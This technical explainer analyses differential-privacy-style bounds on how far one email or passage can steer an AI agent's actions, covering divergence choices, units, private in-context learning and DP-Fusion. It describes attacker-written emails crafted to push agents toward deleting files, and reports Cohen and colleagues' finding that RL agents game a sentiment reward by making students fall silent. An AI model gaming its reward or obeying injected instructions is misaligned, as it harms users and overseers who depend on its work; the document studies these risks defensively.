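With ρ = 0.082, α = 2 and δ = 0.001, this conversion rule gives ε ≈ 6.99. A later refinement in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) lowers ε to 5.60, and a third rule, which *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) checks with a proof assistant, gives 3.78. Part of the ε in a published guarantee may therefore come from the conversion rather than the system.

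Even the best of these results bounds the one-in-a-million event only loosely, at e^3.78 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001, or about 0.00104, compared with 0.00029 from the Rényi bound itself. A designer concerned with a particular rare action should therefore apply the Rényi bound directly. Mironov gives a general inequality for this, P(S) ≤ (e^ρ · Q(S))^((α−1)/α), but it is loose for small ρ and also gives about 0.00104 here. He acknowledges that such guarantees are harder to use than a fixed factor, because we must estimate the baseline risk before we can tell whether the increase is tolerable.

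### Telling the two contexts apart

We can also read an influence bound as a limit on a guessing game. An observer sees one output and has to decide whether the agent read the email or the placeholder. The observer can raise a false alarm, by saying "email" when there was none, or miss the email when it was there. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that the definition of differential privacy is equivalent to a statement about these two error rates. If f is the false-alarm rate and m is the rate of missed detections, *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) gives the condition as

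f + e^ε · m ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · f + m ≥ 1 − δ

If the two rates are equal and δ = 0, each is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This lower bound is 0.48 for ε = 0.082, close to a coin flip, but 0.27 for ε = 1 and under 0.01 for ε = 5.

To apply the game to a harmful action, suppose the observer says "email" exactly when the agent wipes the drive. The false-alarm rate is then the baseline probability of wiping it, and the detection rate is the probability with the email. So the best detection rate any observer could achieve with a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁶ is also the ceiling on the probability, with the email, of an event whose baseline probability is 10⁻⁶. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proposes using the whole curve of achievable error rates as the privacy guarantee, which gives the ceiling for every baseline probability. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*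 (2026) shows how to derive such a curve from Rényi bounds.

The observer's overall accuracy in guessing whether the email is present is much less informative. If the email is present half the time, a limit of 0.082 caps accuracy at 52% under max-divergence in both directions, 57% under Rényi divergence of order 2, 60% under KL divergence and 54% under total variation. These caps are similar even though the ceilings on the rare event's probability differ by a factor of about 75,000, because the event happens too seldom to have much effect on overall accuracy. An auditor who reported only accuracy would miss the difference in those ceilings, which matters most for safety.

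### Choosing the baseline

The designer could define the baseline by removing the email, replacing it with a different email, or replacing it with neutral padding of equal length. Removal is simplest, but it shortens the context and shifts the position of everything after the email, so the bound also covers the effect of having one fewer message. Padding of the kind Thareja and colleagues use avoids this, but a long run of blank characters is unusual input, so the designer should check that the agent responds to it sensibly.

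Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, study how much this choice matters for secrecy in model training. Converting a removal bound into a replacement bound doubles ε, as the first section showed, and also multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. To test whether the gap is real, they trained models with a method that adds noise to each record's contribution, then swapped one record for another chosen to pull the model in the opposite direction. An observer could tell the resulting models apart more reliably than the removal bound suggests, though the results were consistent with the replacement bound. A designer who wants to hide what an email says, and not only whether it arrived, should therefore state the replacement bound.

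A bound on the effect of replacing one item with another can be the wrong choice for preventing steering. If an agent deletes a file whenever an email arrives, whatever the email says, then replacing one email with another changes nothing, and the influence is zero under this definition. The bound would account for the effect of the email's arrival only if the possible replacements included an empty message.

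A bound relative to an unsafe baseline doesn't make an agent safe. Vyas and colleagues describe a prompt that asks a model to print a copyrighted text and includes the text itself. Even a model that never saw the text in training will print it, so their condition holds even though the model copies the text. They consider this reasonable for copyright because the user supplied the text. That reasoning doesn't reassure an agent's operator if the rest of the context already contains an attacker's instruction.

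A bound in both directions can make an unsafe baseline harder to correct. For example, an agent might delete a file in 20% of runs without an email from the file's owner saying that it must be kept. With that email in the context, under a max-divergence limit of 0.082, the agent still deletes the file in at least 18% of runs.

The operator therefore has to measure the baseline's risk. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on such a measurement. It starts with a safe policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that has a known record, and a new policy that may perform better. The user sets an acceptable level of risk, and the method uses the safe policy's record to choose β, the largest ratio allowed between the new policy's probability of any action and the safe policy's. This is more convenient than picking ε by intuition. But the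 guarantee concerns average risk and assumes that the environment stays the same, so it wouldn't cover an attacker who starts writing emails unlike any in the record.

### Choosing the unit

A guarantee also depends on how much text counts as one item. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) said the unit of privacy is one of the things that any description of a guarantee must state. For an agent, the unit could be a token, a passage, a document or everything from one source.

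Suppose an attacker sends four emails, each with three passages of 50 tokens, and the designer limits the max-divergence to 0.082 per unit. The group rule from the first section gives the combined limit.

| Unit | Units the attacker controls | Combined ε | Ceiling on an event with baseline 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 600 | 49.2 | none |
| Passage | 12 | 0.98 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Email | 4 | 0.33 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
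| Everything from the sender | 1 | 0.082 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ |

A limit on each token doesn't bound the attack as a whole, even though it has the same numerical value as the other limits. The problem is worse for the other divergences. Mironov's group rule for Rényi divergence halves the order and triples the limit when the number of items goes from one to two. The rule requires a starting order of at least 4, so a designer who bounds each email at order 2 can't use it. The next example shows why KL divergence has no general group rule.

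The widest unit, everything from one source, gives the strongest guarantee. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses the database version, in which two datasets are neighbours if they differ in all the records of one user. To apply this unit to an agent, the operator would have to know which messages share a source, but an attacker can write from several addresses. The unit also restricts honest senders, because a colleague who sends fifty useful messages has the same limit on total influence as a stranger who sends one.

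Thareja and colleagues instead group tokens by type, such as all names or all dates in a document. They assume that each sensitive token belongs to exactly one group and that revealing one group leaks nothing about another. A date of birth and an age in the same medical note would violate the second assumption if they were in different groups.

### Can a small KL divergence permit very different behavior?

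In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make an argument about reinforcement learning that concerns both the distance and the baseline. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn a numerical reward. Because the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what people want, developers often penalize the agent for its KL divergence from a base policy, typically a language model trained to imitate human text. They hope the agent will then avoid doing anything the humans wouldn't do.

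The base policy only imitates the trusted people, so staying close to it may not keep the agent close to them. Suppose these people never delete a file, while the base policy and the trained agent both delete it in 1% of cases. KL(agent‖base) is then zero and KL(people‖base) is only about 0.01, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite because the agent does something the people never do. Two small KL divergences therefore don't guarantee that the third is small, which is also why KL divergence has no group rule. Imitation training makes KL(people‖base) small, but this direction gives almost no weight to rare bad actions.

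Cohen and colleagues then prove a stronger result about an idealized imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the people's behavior so far, and pick a simple event that has never happened.
2. Modify the hypothesis so that after this event, the people start to pursue the agent's reward in a near-optimal way. The change adds only a few lines to the program, so the new hypothesis begins with almost as much weight as the old one.
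3. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives a meaningful probability to reward-seeking behavior, and an agent can adopt this behavior at a small cost in KL divergence.

The required distance from the baseline depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward, the event and a target level of reward, not on how long the agent then runs. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, which it does extremely slowly.

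The result depends on strong assumptions. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly. Achieving near-maximal reward must be harmful, and the agent must be capable enough to find a policy that does so. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems they tested were too weak to show the full failure, so they looked for parts of it.

In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, with Mixtral-8x7B as both the base policy and the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They capped the KL divergence from the base policy at 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) over a whole 256-token conversation. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the KL limit. After that,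 the base policy also predicted silence, because it was the obvious continuation of the transcript. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's conversations in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

These caps are large. A limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do what its baseline does once in about 22,000 runs, and max-divergence would allow the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a limit of 0.082 would fail, but 10 nats may allow more than it should, since it's hard to believe that one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. The experiment also shows why the limit should apply to the whole rollout. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation without raising the cap, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies were at least as frequent.

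Cohen and colleagues don't recommend total variation as an alternative, because they prove that under a limit on it, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the flawed reward. This holds even if the baseline is a perfect copy of the trusted people. They propose changing the baseline to a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that the agent asks for help. If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, any agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the people. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator.

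Replying to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the plan stops working once we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. For example, we might reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps toward it look unlike anything a person would try. Another suggestion in the replies was to check whether behavior looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text.

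In reward training, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that a policy can exploit a reward to an extreme degree with only a tiny KL divergence when errors in the reward are occasionally enormous, but not when the reward is bounded. In experiments in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), penalizing chi-squared divergence often prevented exploitation better than penalizing KL divergence. This fits the rare-event calculation, because chi-squared divergence is e^(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. However, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports good policies at a large KL divergence from the reference when the reward model is deliberately cautious, so distance from a baseline is a poor measure of harm in itself.

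With an influence bound on an email, unlike in this setting, the baseline is the same agent without the email, so the operator can run it and measure how often it does harm. But an attacker who searches for the most damaging email has the same role as the training process in the experiment. Such an email could use all the influence the bound allows on the few tokens that begin a harmful command. The baseline would then have those tokens in its context too, and might complete the command without further influence from the email.

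## How can many private examples be used with little influence from each?

In-context learning means putting worked examples in a model's prompt so it can follow their pattern without any change to its parameters. For example, an office agent could learn how its user files email by reading messages the user has already filed. If every message goes into one prompt, nothing limits how far one of them can shift the output. Private in-context learning gives each model call only one or a few examples and adds randomness when combining the calls' predictions.

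### Noisy voting

The simplest way to combine predictions is a vote. For each query, Wu and colleagues do the following:

1. Split the private examples into groups that don't overlap.
2. Put each group into its own prompt, followed by the query.
3. Run the model once on each prompt and count the answers.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise to each count and release the answer with the highest total.

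Each example appears in only one prompt, so replacing it can change only one vote.

The exponential mechanism, another standard way of adding randomness, is easier to work out by hand. It draws an answer at random and favors answers with more votes. If n_y prompts vote for answer y, then

Pr(y) = exp(ε · n_y / 2) / Σ_v exp(ε · n_v / 2)

Suppose eight filed messages vote on where a new email belongs, with ε = 1. We then replace one message that voted for "Invoices" with one that votes for "Contracts".

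| Folder | Votes | Probability | Votes after the replacement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 5 | 0.69 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Contracts | 2 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Personal | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Spam | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.07 |

"Contracts" becomes about twice as likely, which is within the permitted factor of e ≈ 2.72. The extra vote multiplies the weight of "Contracts" by e^(ε/2), and the lost vote can shrink the denominator by at most the same factor, so no probability can rise by more than e^ε. If we removed a message and its vote instead of replacing it, the limit would be e^(ε/2).

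The bound barely reduces accuracy when there are many votes. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions (50, 20, 10 and 0), the agent picks "Invoices" in all but about three runs in ten million, although ε is still 1.

With few votes, the added randomness can be dangerous. If all eight messages vote for "Invoices" and ε = 1, the agent still picks "Spam" about 1.7% of the time. That matters little for filing, but if deleting the email were an option, the agent would sometimes do so even though no example suggested it.

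When δ = 0, some of this risk is unavoidable. Suppose an agent almost always picks the folder that all J of its examples favor. Changing all J examples from favoring "Invoices" to favoring "Spam" takes J replacements, so by the group rule, "Spam" must have a probability of at least about e^(−Jε) even when every example favors "Invoices". For J = 8 and ε = 1, this is about 0.0003. A designer should therefore remove dangerous actions from the list of options before the vote. This doesn't weaken the bound as long as the list doesn't depend on the examples.

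### Sharing one bound among many queries

Each new vote uses the private examples again and adds to their total influence. Wu and colleagues reduce the added influence by drawing a random subset of the examples for each query. They draw 40 of 8,000 examples and split them into ten prompts of four, so each example has about a 1 in 200 chance of being used in a given vote.

If an example takes part with probability r, then with probability 1 − r it can't affect the answer at all. Otherwise, it can raise a probability by a factor of at most e^ε. Averaging the two cases gives a new limit:

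ε′ = ln(1 + r(e^ε − 1))

Random sampling with r = 1/200 reduces an ε of 1 to 0.0086. This reduction depends on the adversary not knowing which examples were sampled. Sampling also wouldn't help an agent that has to read one particular email, because the agent can't leave that email out at random.

In their experiments, a single guarantee covers 10,000 queries, so each example takes part in about 50 of them. On AGNews, a set of news articles to sort into four topics, GPT-3 Babbage, an older OpenAI model, scored 52.6% without examples. Noisy voting raised this to 75.5% at ε = 1 and 81.0% at ε = 3. A single prompt with four examples and no privacy scored only 68.8% on average, because its accuracy varied widely with the choice of examples. Voting without noise scored 82.2%, so most of the gain over the single prompt came from combining several prompts.

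Examples were much less useful on TREC, a task of sorting questions into six types. Accuracy was 23.0% without examples, 24.5% with noisy voting at ε = 1 and 27.0% with an ordinary four-example prompt. Privacy reduced accuracy only slightly on this task, but that isn't very informative because even the ordinary examples added only 4 points.

### Writing a prompt that the agent can reuse

A system that votes on every query will eventually use up any fixed limit on influence. Instead, it can use the private examples once to produce a prompt, which the agent can then use for any number of queries. The later answers depend on the examples only through that prompt, so by the post-processing property they add nothing to the examples' influence.

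In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) produce such a prompt from public texts. They use 200 prompts, each containing one private example, to label each public text by a noisy vote, and skip texts on which the prompts disagree too much. They then choose the labeled text that works best as an example, testing the candidates on other newly labeled public texts so that the choice doesn't use the private data again.

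They tested this with GPT-3 Babbage on DBPedia, a task of sorting descriptions into 14 categories. The resulting prompt reached 80.3% accuracy with ε = 0.194 and δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 44.2% without examples and 85.6% with the best private example. Accuracy was still 74.6% when the public texts were news articles. It leveled off at about 100 public texts.

Duan and colleagues attribute the small ε to strong agreement among the prompts. If 190 of 200 prompts vote the same way, replacing one example will rarely change the result, so their accounting assigns a smaller ε. The reported ε therefore applies to the data they tested. Examples that produce more disagreement, including any that an attacker supplies, could require a larger one.

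If no suitable public texts exist, the system can write new examples. Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, build each synthetic example one token at a time:

1. Draw a random set of private examples and split it into groups.
2. For each group, get the model's probabilities for the next token of a similar example.
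3. Keep only the 100 tokens that are most probable when the model reads the instruction without any private examples.
4. Average the groups' probabilities, add noise and append the token with the highest result.

The third step doesn't use the private examples, so it reduces the chance that noise will select an absurd token without adding to their influence. The process repeats until the synthetic example is complete, and every token adds to the private examples' influence.

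The next table gives the accuracy of GPT-3 Babbage with four synthetic examples. In the last column, Tang and colleagues report the better of two results without privacy, one with real examples and one with synthetic examples generated without noise.

| Task | No examples | Synthetic examples made without private data | Synthetic examples at ε = 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 47.9% | 68.0% | 64.1% | 69.3% |
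| DBPedia | 30.4% | 60.4% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| TREC | 35.4% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 50.6% |

On AGNews, the model did better with examples it invented from the instruction alone than with private ones at ε = 1. The same happened on DBPedia with Davinci, the largest model tested, which scored 90.4% with invented examples and 87.2% with private ones at ε = 4. Invented examples are worth trying first because making them uses no private data, so their ε is zero.

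The guarantee is also weaker than it looks from ε alone, because Tang and colleagues set δ to one over the number of private examples, far above the usual recommendation. On AGNews, reducing δ from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raises ε from 1 to 1.9.

### Adding clipped log-probabilities

A vote discards how confident each prediction was. A model that gives "reply" a probability of 0.51 casts the same vote as one that gives it 0.99. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, keep this information by adding log-probabilities instead of votes. They make one model call per example and choose each token as follows:

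1. For every possible token y, take the logarithm of the probability p_j(y) that call j gives it.
2. Raise any value below −γ to −γ, so that each call's score lies between −γ and 0. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the scores from all the calls.
4. Draw a token with the exponential mechanism, using these sums in place of vote counts.

For an answer of one token, the probabilities are

Pr(y) ∝ exp( (ε / 2γ) · Σ_j clip(ln p_j(y)) )

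Replacing one example changes each sum by at most γ, so by the same argument as for votes, a token's probability changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Published values of ε for this method are for replacing an example, not removing one.

(The formula printed in the paper sets values below −γ to 0, which would give nearly impossible tokens the best possible score. This is probably a misprint, because the reported effect of clipping on the probabilities fits the rule in step 2. The bound holds in either case, since both rules keep the scores between −γ and 0.)

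In the experiments, γ = 2. With ε = 4, the multiplier ε/2γ is then exactly 1, so the method simply multiplies the clipped probabilities and rescales them. Suppose three examples give these predictions about a new email:

| Call | Probability of "reply" | Clipped logarithm | Probability of "archive" | Clipped logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.10 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
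| 3 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Sum | | −2.62 | | −2.97 |

The weights are e^−2.62 ≈ 0.073 and e^−2.97 ≈ 0.051, so the agent archives the email 41% of the time. If the third example is replaced with one that gives "reply" a probability of 0.99, the chance of archiving falls to 1.4%. That is a change by a factor of about 31, within the permitted e⁴ ≈ 55. With ε = 1, the same replacement would only lower the chance from 48% to 25%.

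At ε = 4, one example can still determine what the agent does when there are few others. If an attacker supplies three examples, the limit on their combined influence rules out very little.

### Accuracy with eight examples

Romijnders and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with eight examples in the context. They used ε = 4 for the three text classification tasks but don't state the value for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Repeated subsampling averages noisy predictions from many random subsets of the examples.

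| Task | No examples | Noisy voting | Repeated subsampling | Private PoEtry | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 65.4% | 65.5% | 80.7% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| DBPedia | 71.2% | 46.3% | 70.3% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| TREC | 68.4% | 52.4% | 72.2% | 78.9% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K, first digit only | 14% | 20.3% | not reported | 40.9% | 44.5% |

Private PoEtry comes within four percentage points of the non-private result on every task. Results were similar with Llama 3.1-8B, and an attack for identifying the private examples was much less successful when the method was used.

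Romijnders and colleagues reduced GSM8K to predicting the first digit of the answer, so a prediction of "4" counts as correct whether the answer is 4, 42 or 480. The result therefore doesn't measure whether the model can solve math problems privately. The three text classification tasks also have one-token answers, so none of these experiments needed the algorithm's loop for longer outputs.

The ε values in Private PoEtry aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues either. In Private PoEtry, ε = 4 covers one answer to one query, while Wu and colleagues spread an ε of 1 or 3 over 10,000 queries.

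These results may also understate how well noisy voting can work. With 25 examples, it scored 85.7% on DBPedia, only 2.3 points below Private PoEtry, so most of the individual votes must have been useful. If six of eight votes agreed, the exponential mechanism with ε = 4 would pick the winner more than 99.9% of the time. The 46.3% score with eight examples therefore probably comes more from the kind of noise in the voting baseline than from the information lost in voting.

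A separate image test supports this explanation. A model had to learn made-up names for objects from eight examples. Without noise, Romijnders and colleagues got 82.7% by combining clipped probabilities and 80.7% by voting. With ε = 1, the scores fell to 53.7% and 39.4%, widening the gap from 2 points to more than 14. Applying the exponential mechanism to both votes and log-probabilities would show how much of the improvement comes from keeping the model's confidence.

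With 25 examples, Private PoEtry answered 2,500 AGNews queries in 0.8 hours on one A100 processor, compared with 6.1 hours for the synthetic-example method and 23.8 hours for repeated subsampling.

### What is lost when the model reads each example alone?

Voting with one example per prompt and Private PoEtry both assume that the model can learn from each example separately. Romijnders and colleagues write the approximation as

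p(y | query, all examples) ≈ (1/Z) · Π_j p(y | query, example j)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This works when each example is separate evidence for the same answer, as when eight filed invoices show where the next one belongs.

Splitting the examples across separate calls fails when the answer depends on a combination of them. Suppose one message says that all mail from a supplier belongs under "Falcon", and another says that the "Falcon" folder is now called "Osprey". A call that reads only one of these messages can't work out that the supplier's mail belongs under "Osprey", and adding more calls of the same kind wouldn't help.

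The image test shows a milder version of the problem. With only one labeled picture of each object, the name could refer to the object, its color or the background. Processing the examples separately reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 82.7% before any noise was added. Romijnders and colleagues therefore put two image examples in each call. The bound stays the same because replacing one example still affects only one call, but half as many calls are available to outweigh the randomness. On AGNews, pairing the examples reduced accuracy.

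Multiplying the predictions also counts the model's prior once per call. Suppose the model gives "reply" a probability of 0.6 and "archive" 0.4 without examples, and each of eight calls includes an example that doesn't change these probabilities. The product favors "reply" by 0.6⁸ to 0.4⁸, which raises its probability to 96%. Even an uninformative example therefore shifts the output, so the designer can't assume that a blank placeholder has no effect on the baseline.

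Romijnders and colleagues defend the approximation with a theorem. They assume the log-probability of an answer is a sum of contributions from the individual examples plus an interaction term that stays below a fixed size. As the number of examples J grows, the interaction becomes negligible compared with the sum. But the printed proof omits a factor of J when converting average scores into probabilities. With that factor restored, the argument shows that the two methods agree on the best-supported answer when J is large and one answer clearly leads. It doesn't show that they give similar probabilities to rare actions when there are only eight examples.

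### Longer answers

Whole sentences are much harder to combine than labels. Wu and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, so two prompts will almost never produce the same one. Voting on each token avoids this problem, but every token then adds to the examples' influence.

A related problem is that clipping can leave very unlikely tokens with too much combined weight. Suppose eight examples each give the right next token a probability of 0.6, with γ = 2 and ε = 4 for this token alone. The right token's weight is 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017. A token to which every call gives almost no probability has a weight of e^−16, or about 10⁻⁷, but 50,000 such tokens add up to about 0.006. If the software draws from the whole vocabulary, it will pick one of them about a quarter of the time.

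Dividing an ε of 4 evenly among 50 tokens makes this far worse, because each token then gets only 0.08. Keeping the chance of drawing an unsupported token below 1% at each step would take about 390 examples, each leading the model to put all its probability on the right token. Restricting the choice to tokens that are plausible without the private examples, as Tang and colleagues do, reduces the problem considerably.

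Wu and colleagues have each prompt produce a complete answer and combine only a summary of the answers, which avoids voting on every token. In one version, they convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and add noise to the average embedding. They then choose the answer closest to that noisy average from a set that the model wrote without private examples. In the other version, they count the words in the answers, privately select the most common ones and have the model write a new answer from those keywords.

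The keyword method did well when answers were short. On questions about scanned documents, it scored 59.9 out of 100 at ε = 1 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. This compares with 19.1 without examples and 50.7 with one example and without privacy protection. On summaries of conversations, the best keyword method scored 40.0, compared with 35.3 without examples and 43.3 with four examples and without privacy protection.

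In *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) use public examples to handle longer answers. They run 100 prompts with private examples and 100 with public ones, then group the answers by meaning with a clustering method that adds noise. For each of the largest groups, they take the public answer closest to the center, and the model picks the best of these candidates. The private examples can influence which public answer is chosen, but no text from a private answer reaches the output. This could also help against steering if an attacker can't write the public examples.

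The experiments compared the method with a prompt that contained only public examples, using medical questions and summaries of conversations. The figures are ROUGE-1 scores.

| Task | Public examples only | Private method at ε = 1 | Four private examples, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 28.3 | 25.9 | 29.0 |
| Summaries | 32.5 | 36.6 | 37.2 |

On the medical questions, the private method's answers had less word overlap with the reference answers than those generated with the public examples alone, but GPT-4o rated the private method's answers slightly higher (2.82 against 2.75 out of 5). The keyword method scored only 19.1 on this task, where answers are usually longer than three sentences.

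Better public examples could explain some of the gain on summaries, because the private method used public examples from the same source as the private ones, while the public-only prompt used examples from a different source. The quality of the public examples matters, since replacing them with 100 poorly matched ones reduced the private method's BLEU score on the medical questions, another measure of overlap, from 22.2 to 17.4 at ε = 1. Joo and colleagues acknowledge that influence still accumulates with every query, and suggest replacing the private examples once it reaches a limit.

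*InvisibleInk* (2025) also generates text under differential privacy, and is designed to keep quality high and computation low. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) adds noise to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of randomizing the output tokens. The privacy loss then depends on how many times the system adds noise, not on how many tokens it processes. This matters for images because a single picture can take up hundreds of tokens.

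### Choosing the most relevant examples

The examples most similar to the current query are usually more useful to an agent than a random selection. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) studies the setting in which a search function retrieves such examples from a private collection before the model answers.

If the agent always retrieves the eight emails closest to the query, adding a new email to the collection can push another one out. The designer then needs the replacement bound of e^ε, even when only the effect of adding the email matters. The agent also loses the benefit of random sampling, because an email that closely matches the query will be used every time. An attacker who can guess what users will ask could write emails that the search function is likely to retrieve.

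## How can the influence of one particular passage be bounded?

When an agent has to read and answer one supplier's email, the designer needs to limit how far the email shifts the probability distribution for each token the agent writes. Random sampling and voting don't help in this case.

Thareja and colleagues' method, DP-Fusion, limits the influence of marked text by running the model with and without it and blending the two output distributions. The method gives the full-context distribution as much weight as possible while keeping the blend within a fixed distance of the distribution produced without that text.

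### Blending with the baseline

DP-Fusion writes a text one token at a time:

1. Mark the tokens whose influence needs a limit and sort them into m groups. For an agent, a group could be one email or one retrieved passage.
2. Run the model with placeholders in place of every group. This gives the baseline distribution for the next token.
3. For each group, run the model again with only that group visible.
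4. For each group, find the largest mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the blend, λ · (distribution with the group) + (1 − λ) · baseline, within a distance ρ of the baseline. The distance is the larger of the two order-2 Rényi divergences.
5. Average the m blends and draw the next token from the result.
6. Add that token to every version of the context and return to step 2.

The software chooses a new λ for every token. This λ can be 1 when the email barely changes the model's prediction, but it falls when the email changes the prediction a lot.

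Suppose an agent has a vocabulary of three words, and its designer sets ρ = 0.1. The agent reads only one of two emails, either a request to delete a file or a request for an answer. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word | Baseline | With the deletion email | Blend, λ = 0.066 | With the question email | Blend, λ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| archive | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.553 |
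| reply | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.291 | 0.59 | 0.437 |
| delete | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

At order 2, the divergence of a blend from the baseline has a simple form. If P is the distribution with the email and Q is the baseline, then

D₂(blend‖Q) = ln(1 + λ² · Σ_x (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x))

For the deletion email, the sum is 0.25/0.70 + 0.0001/0.29 + 0.2401/0.01 ≈ 24.4. Almost all of it comes from "delete", because the formula divides by that word's small baseline probability. Setting the divergence to 0.1 gives λ = √(0.105/24.4) ≈ 0.066. The divergence in the other direction is then 0.026, so the blend meets both limits.

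The same limit therefore lets through about half of the change the question email would make, but only a fifteenth of the change the deletion email would make. The software reduces λ more for the deletion email because that email greatly increases the probability of a word that is rare under the baseline, regardless of whether deletion is harmful.

The divergence from Q to the blend has no equally simple formula, so the software finds λ by bisection. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. For the deletion email, λ = 0.5 gives a divergence of 1.96, which is too large, so the software discards the upper half of the range. It also rejects 0.25 and 0.125, then accepts 0.0625, where the divergence is 0.09. It next tests the midpoint between 0.0625 and 0.125. The search ends when the range is no wider than 0.0001, and the software uses the lower end, which is within the limit.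 Bisection works here because the divergence never falls as λ rises.

When the purpose is secrecy, the operator must hide λ, because a small λ reveals that the email would have changed the output a lot. The software must also sample from the whole blend, because greedy decoding would undo the limit. Keeping only the most probable tokens before sampling can increase the email's influence, because the email may affect which tokens remain.

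Each token requires m + 1 runs of the model. Thareja and colleagues report that these runs can happen in parallel with little delay, but the total computation still grows with the number of groups, which could be a serious obstacle for very long inputs. According to *DP-MIND* (2026), existing methods for private inference don't systematically address contexts of a million tokens.

### PMixED, the method behind DP-Fusion

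DP-Fusion adapts PMixED, a method for protecting training data introduced in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024). PMixED splits a private collection of texts into N parts and trains a separate copy of a public model on each part. For every token, it blends each selected copy's prediction with the public model's, averages the blends and draws from the average. It adds no noise to the probabilities because drawing a token is already random.

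The experiments measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 30 tokens, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, the public version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 38.63. Ordinary training on the private texts reduced it to 25.11, and PMixED with 80 copies reduced it to 31.95. PMixED therefore kept about half of the improvement, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for 1,024 predictions.

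DP-Fusion replaces PMixED's public model with the same model run without the marked text. Because the private information is in the context instead of the training data, DP-Fusion doesn't need to train any copies. PMixED also reduces the influence of each part of the data by using only a random 3% of its copies, on average, for each token, while DP-Fusion uses every marked group each time.

### The guarantee for a whole text

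Thareja and colleagues write the limit ρ as αβ, where α is the order of the Rényi divergence. For a text of T tokens, their theorem gives each group an (ε, δ) guarantee with

ε = T/(α − 1) · ln( (m − 1)/m + (1/m) · e^((α−1)·4β) ) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The first term adds up the same allowance for each token. The logarithm contains the weights (m − 1)/m and 1/m because each group affects only one of the m blends. The last term comes from Mironov's conversion of a Rényi bound to ε and δ.

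The paper refers readers to PMixED for the proof, but PMixED's formula has 4αβ in the exponent where the paper's has 4β. The reported values of ε, from about 16 to 66, are consistent with PMixED's formula for eight groups, 900 tokens and δ near 10⁻⁵. The paper's own formula, with its stated δ of 0.001, would give a range of about 9 to 31.

PMixED's proof also makes a different comparison. Its neighbouring systems differ by a whole copy of the model, so it has to compare one copy's blend with the average of the others. Each blend is close to the public model, but two blends may be farther from each other. Flemings and colleagues use a triangle-like inequality to argue that if both blends are within ρ of the public model, they are within 4ρ of each other.

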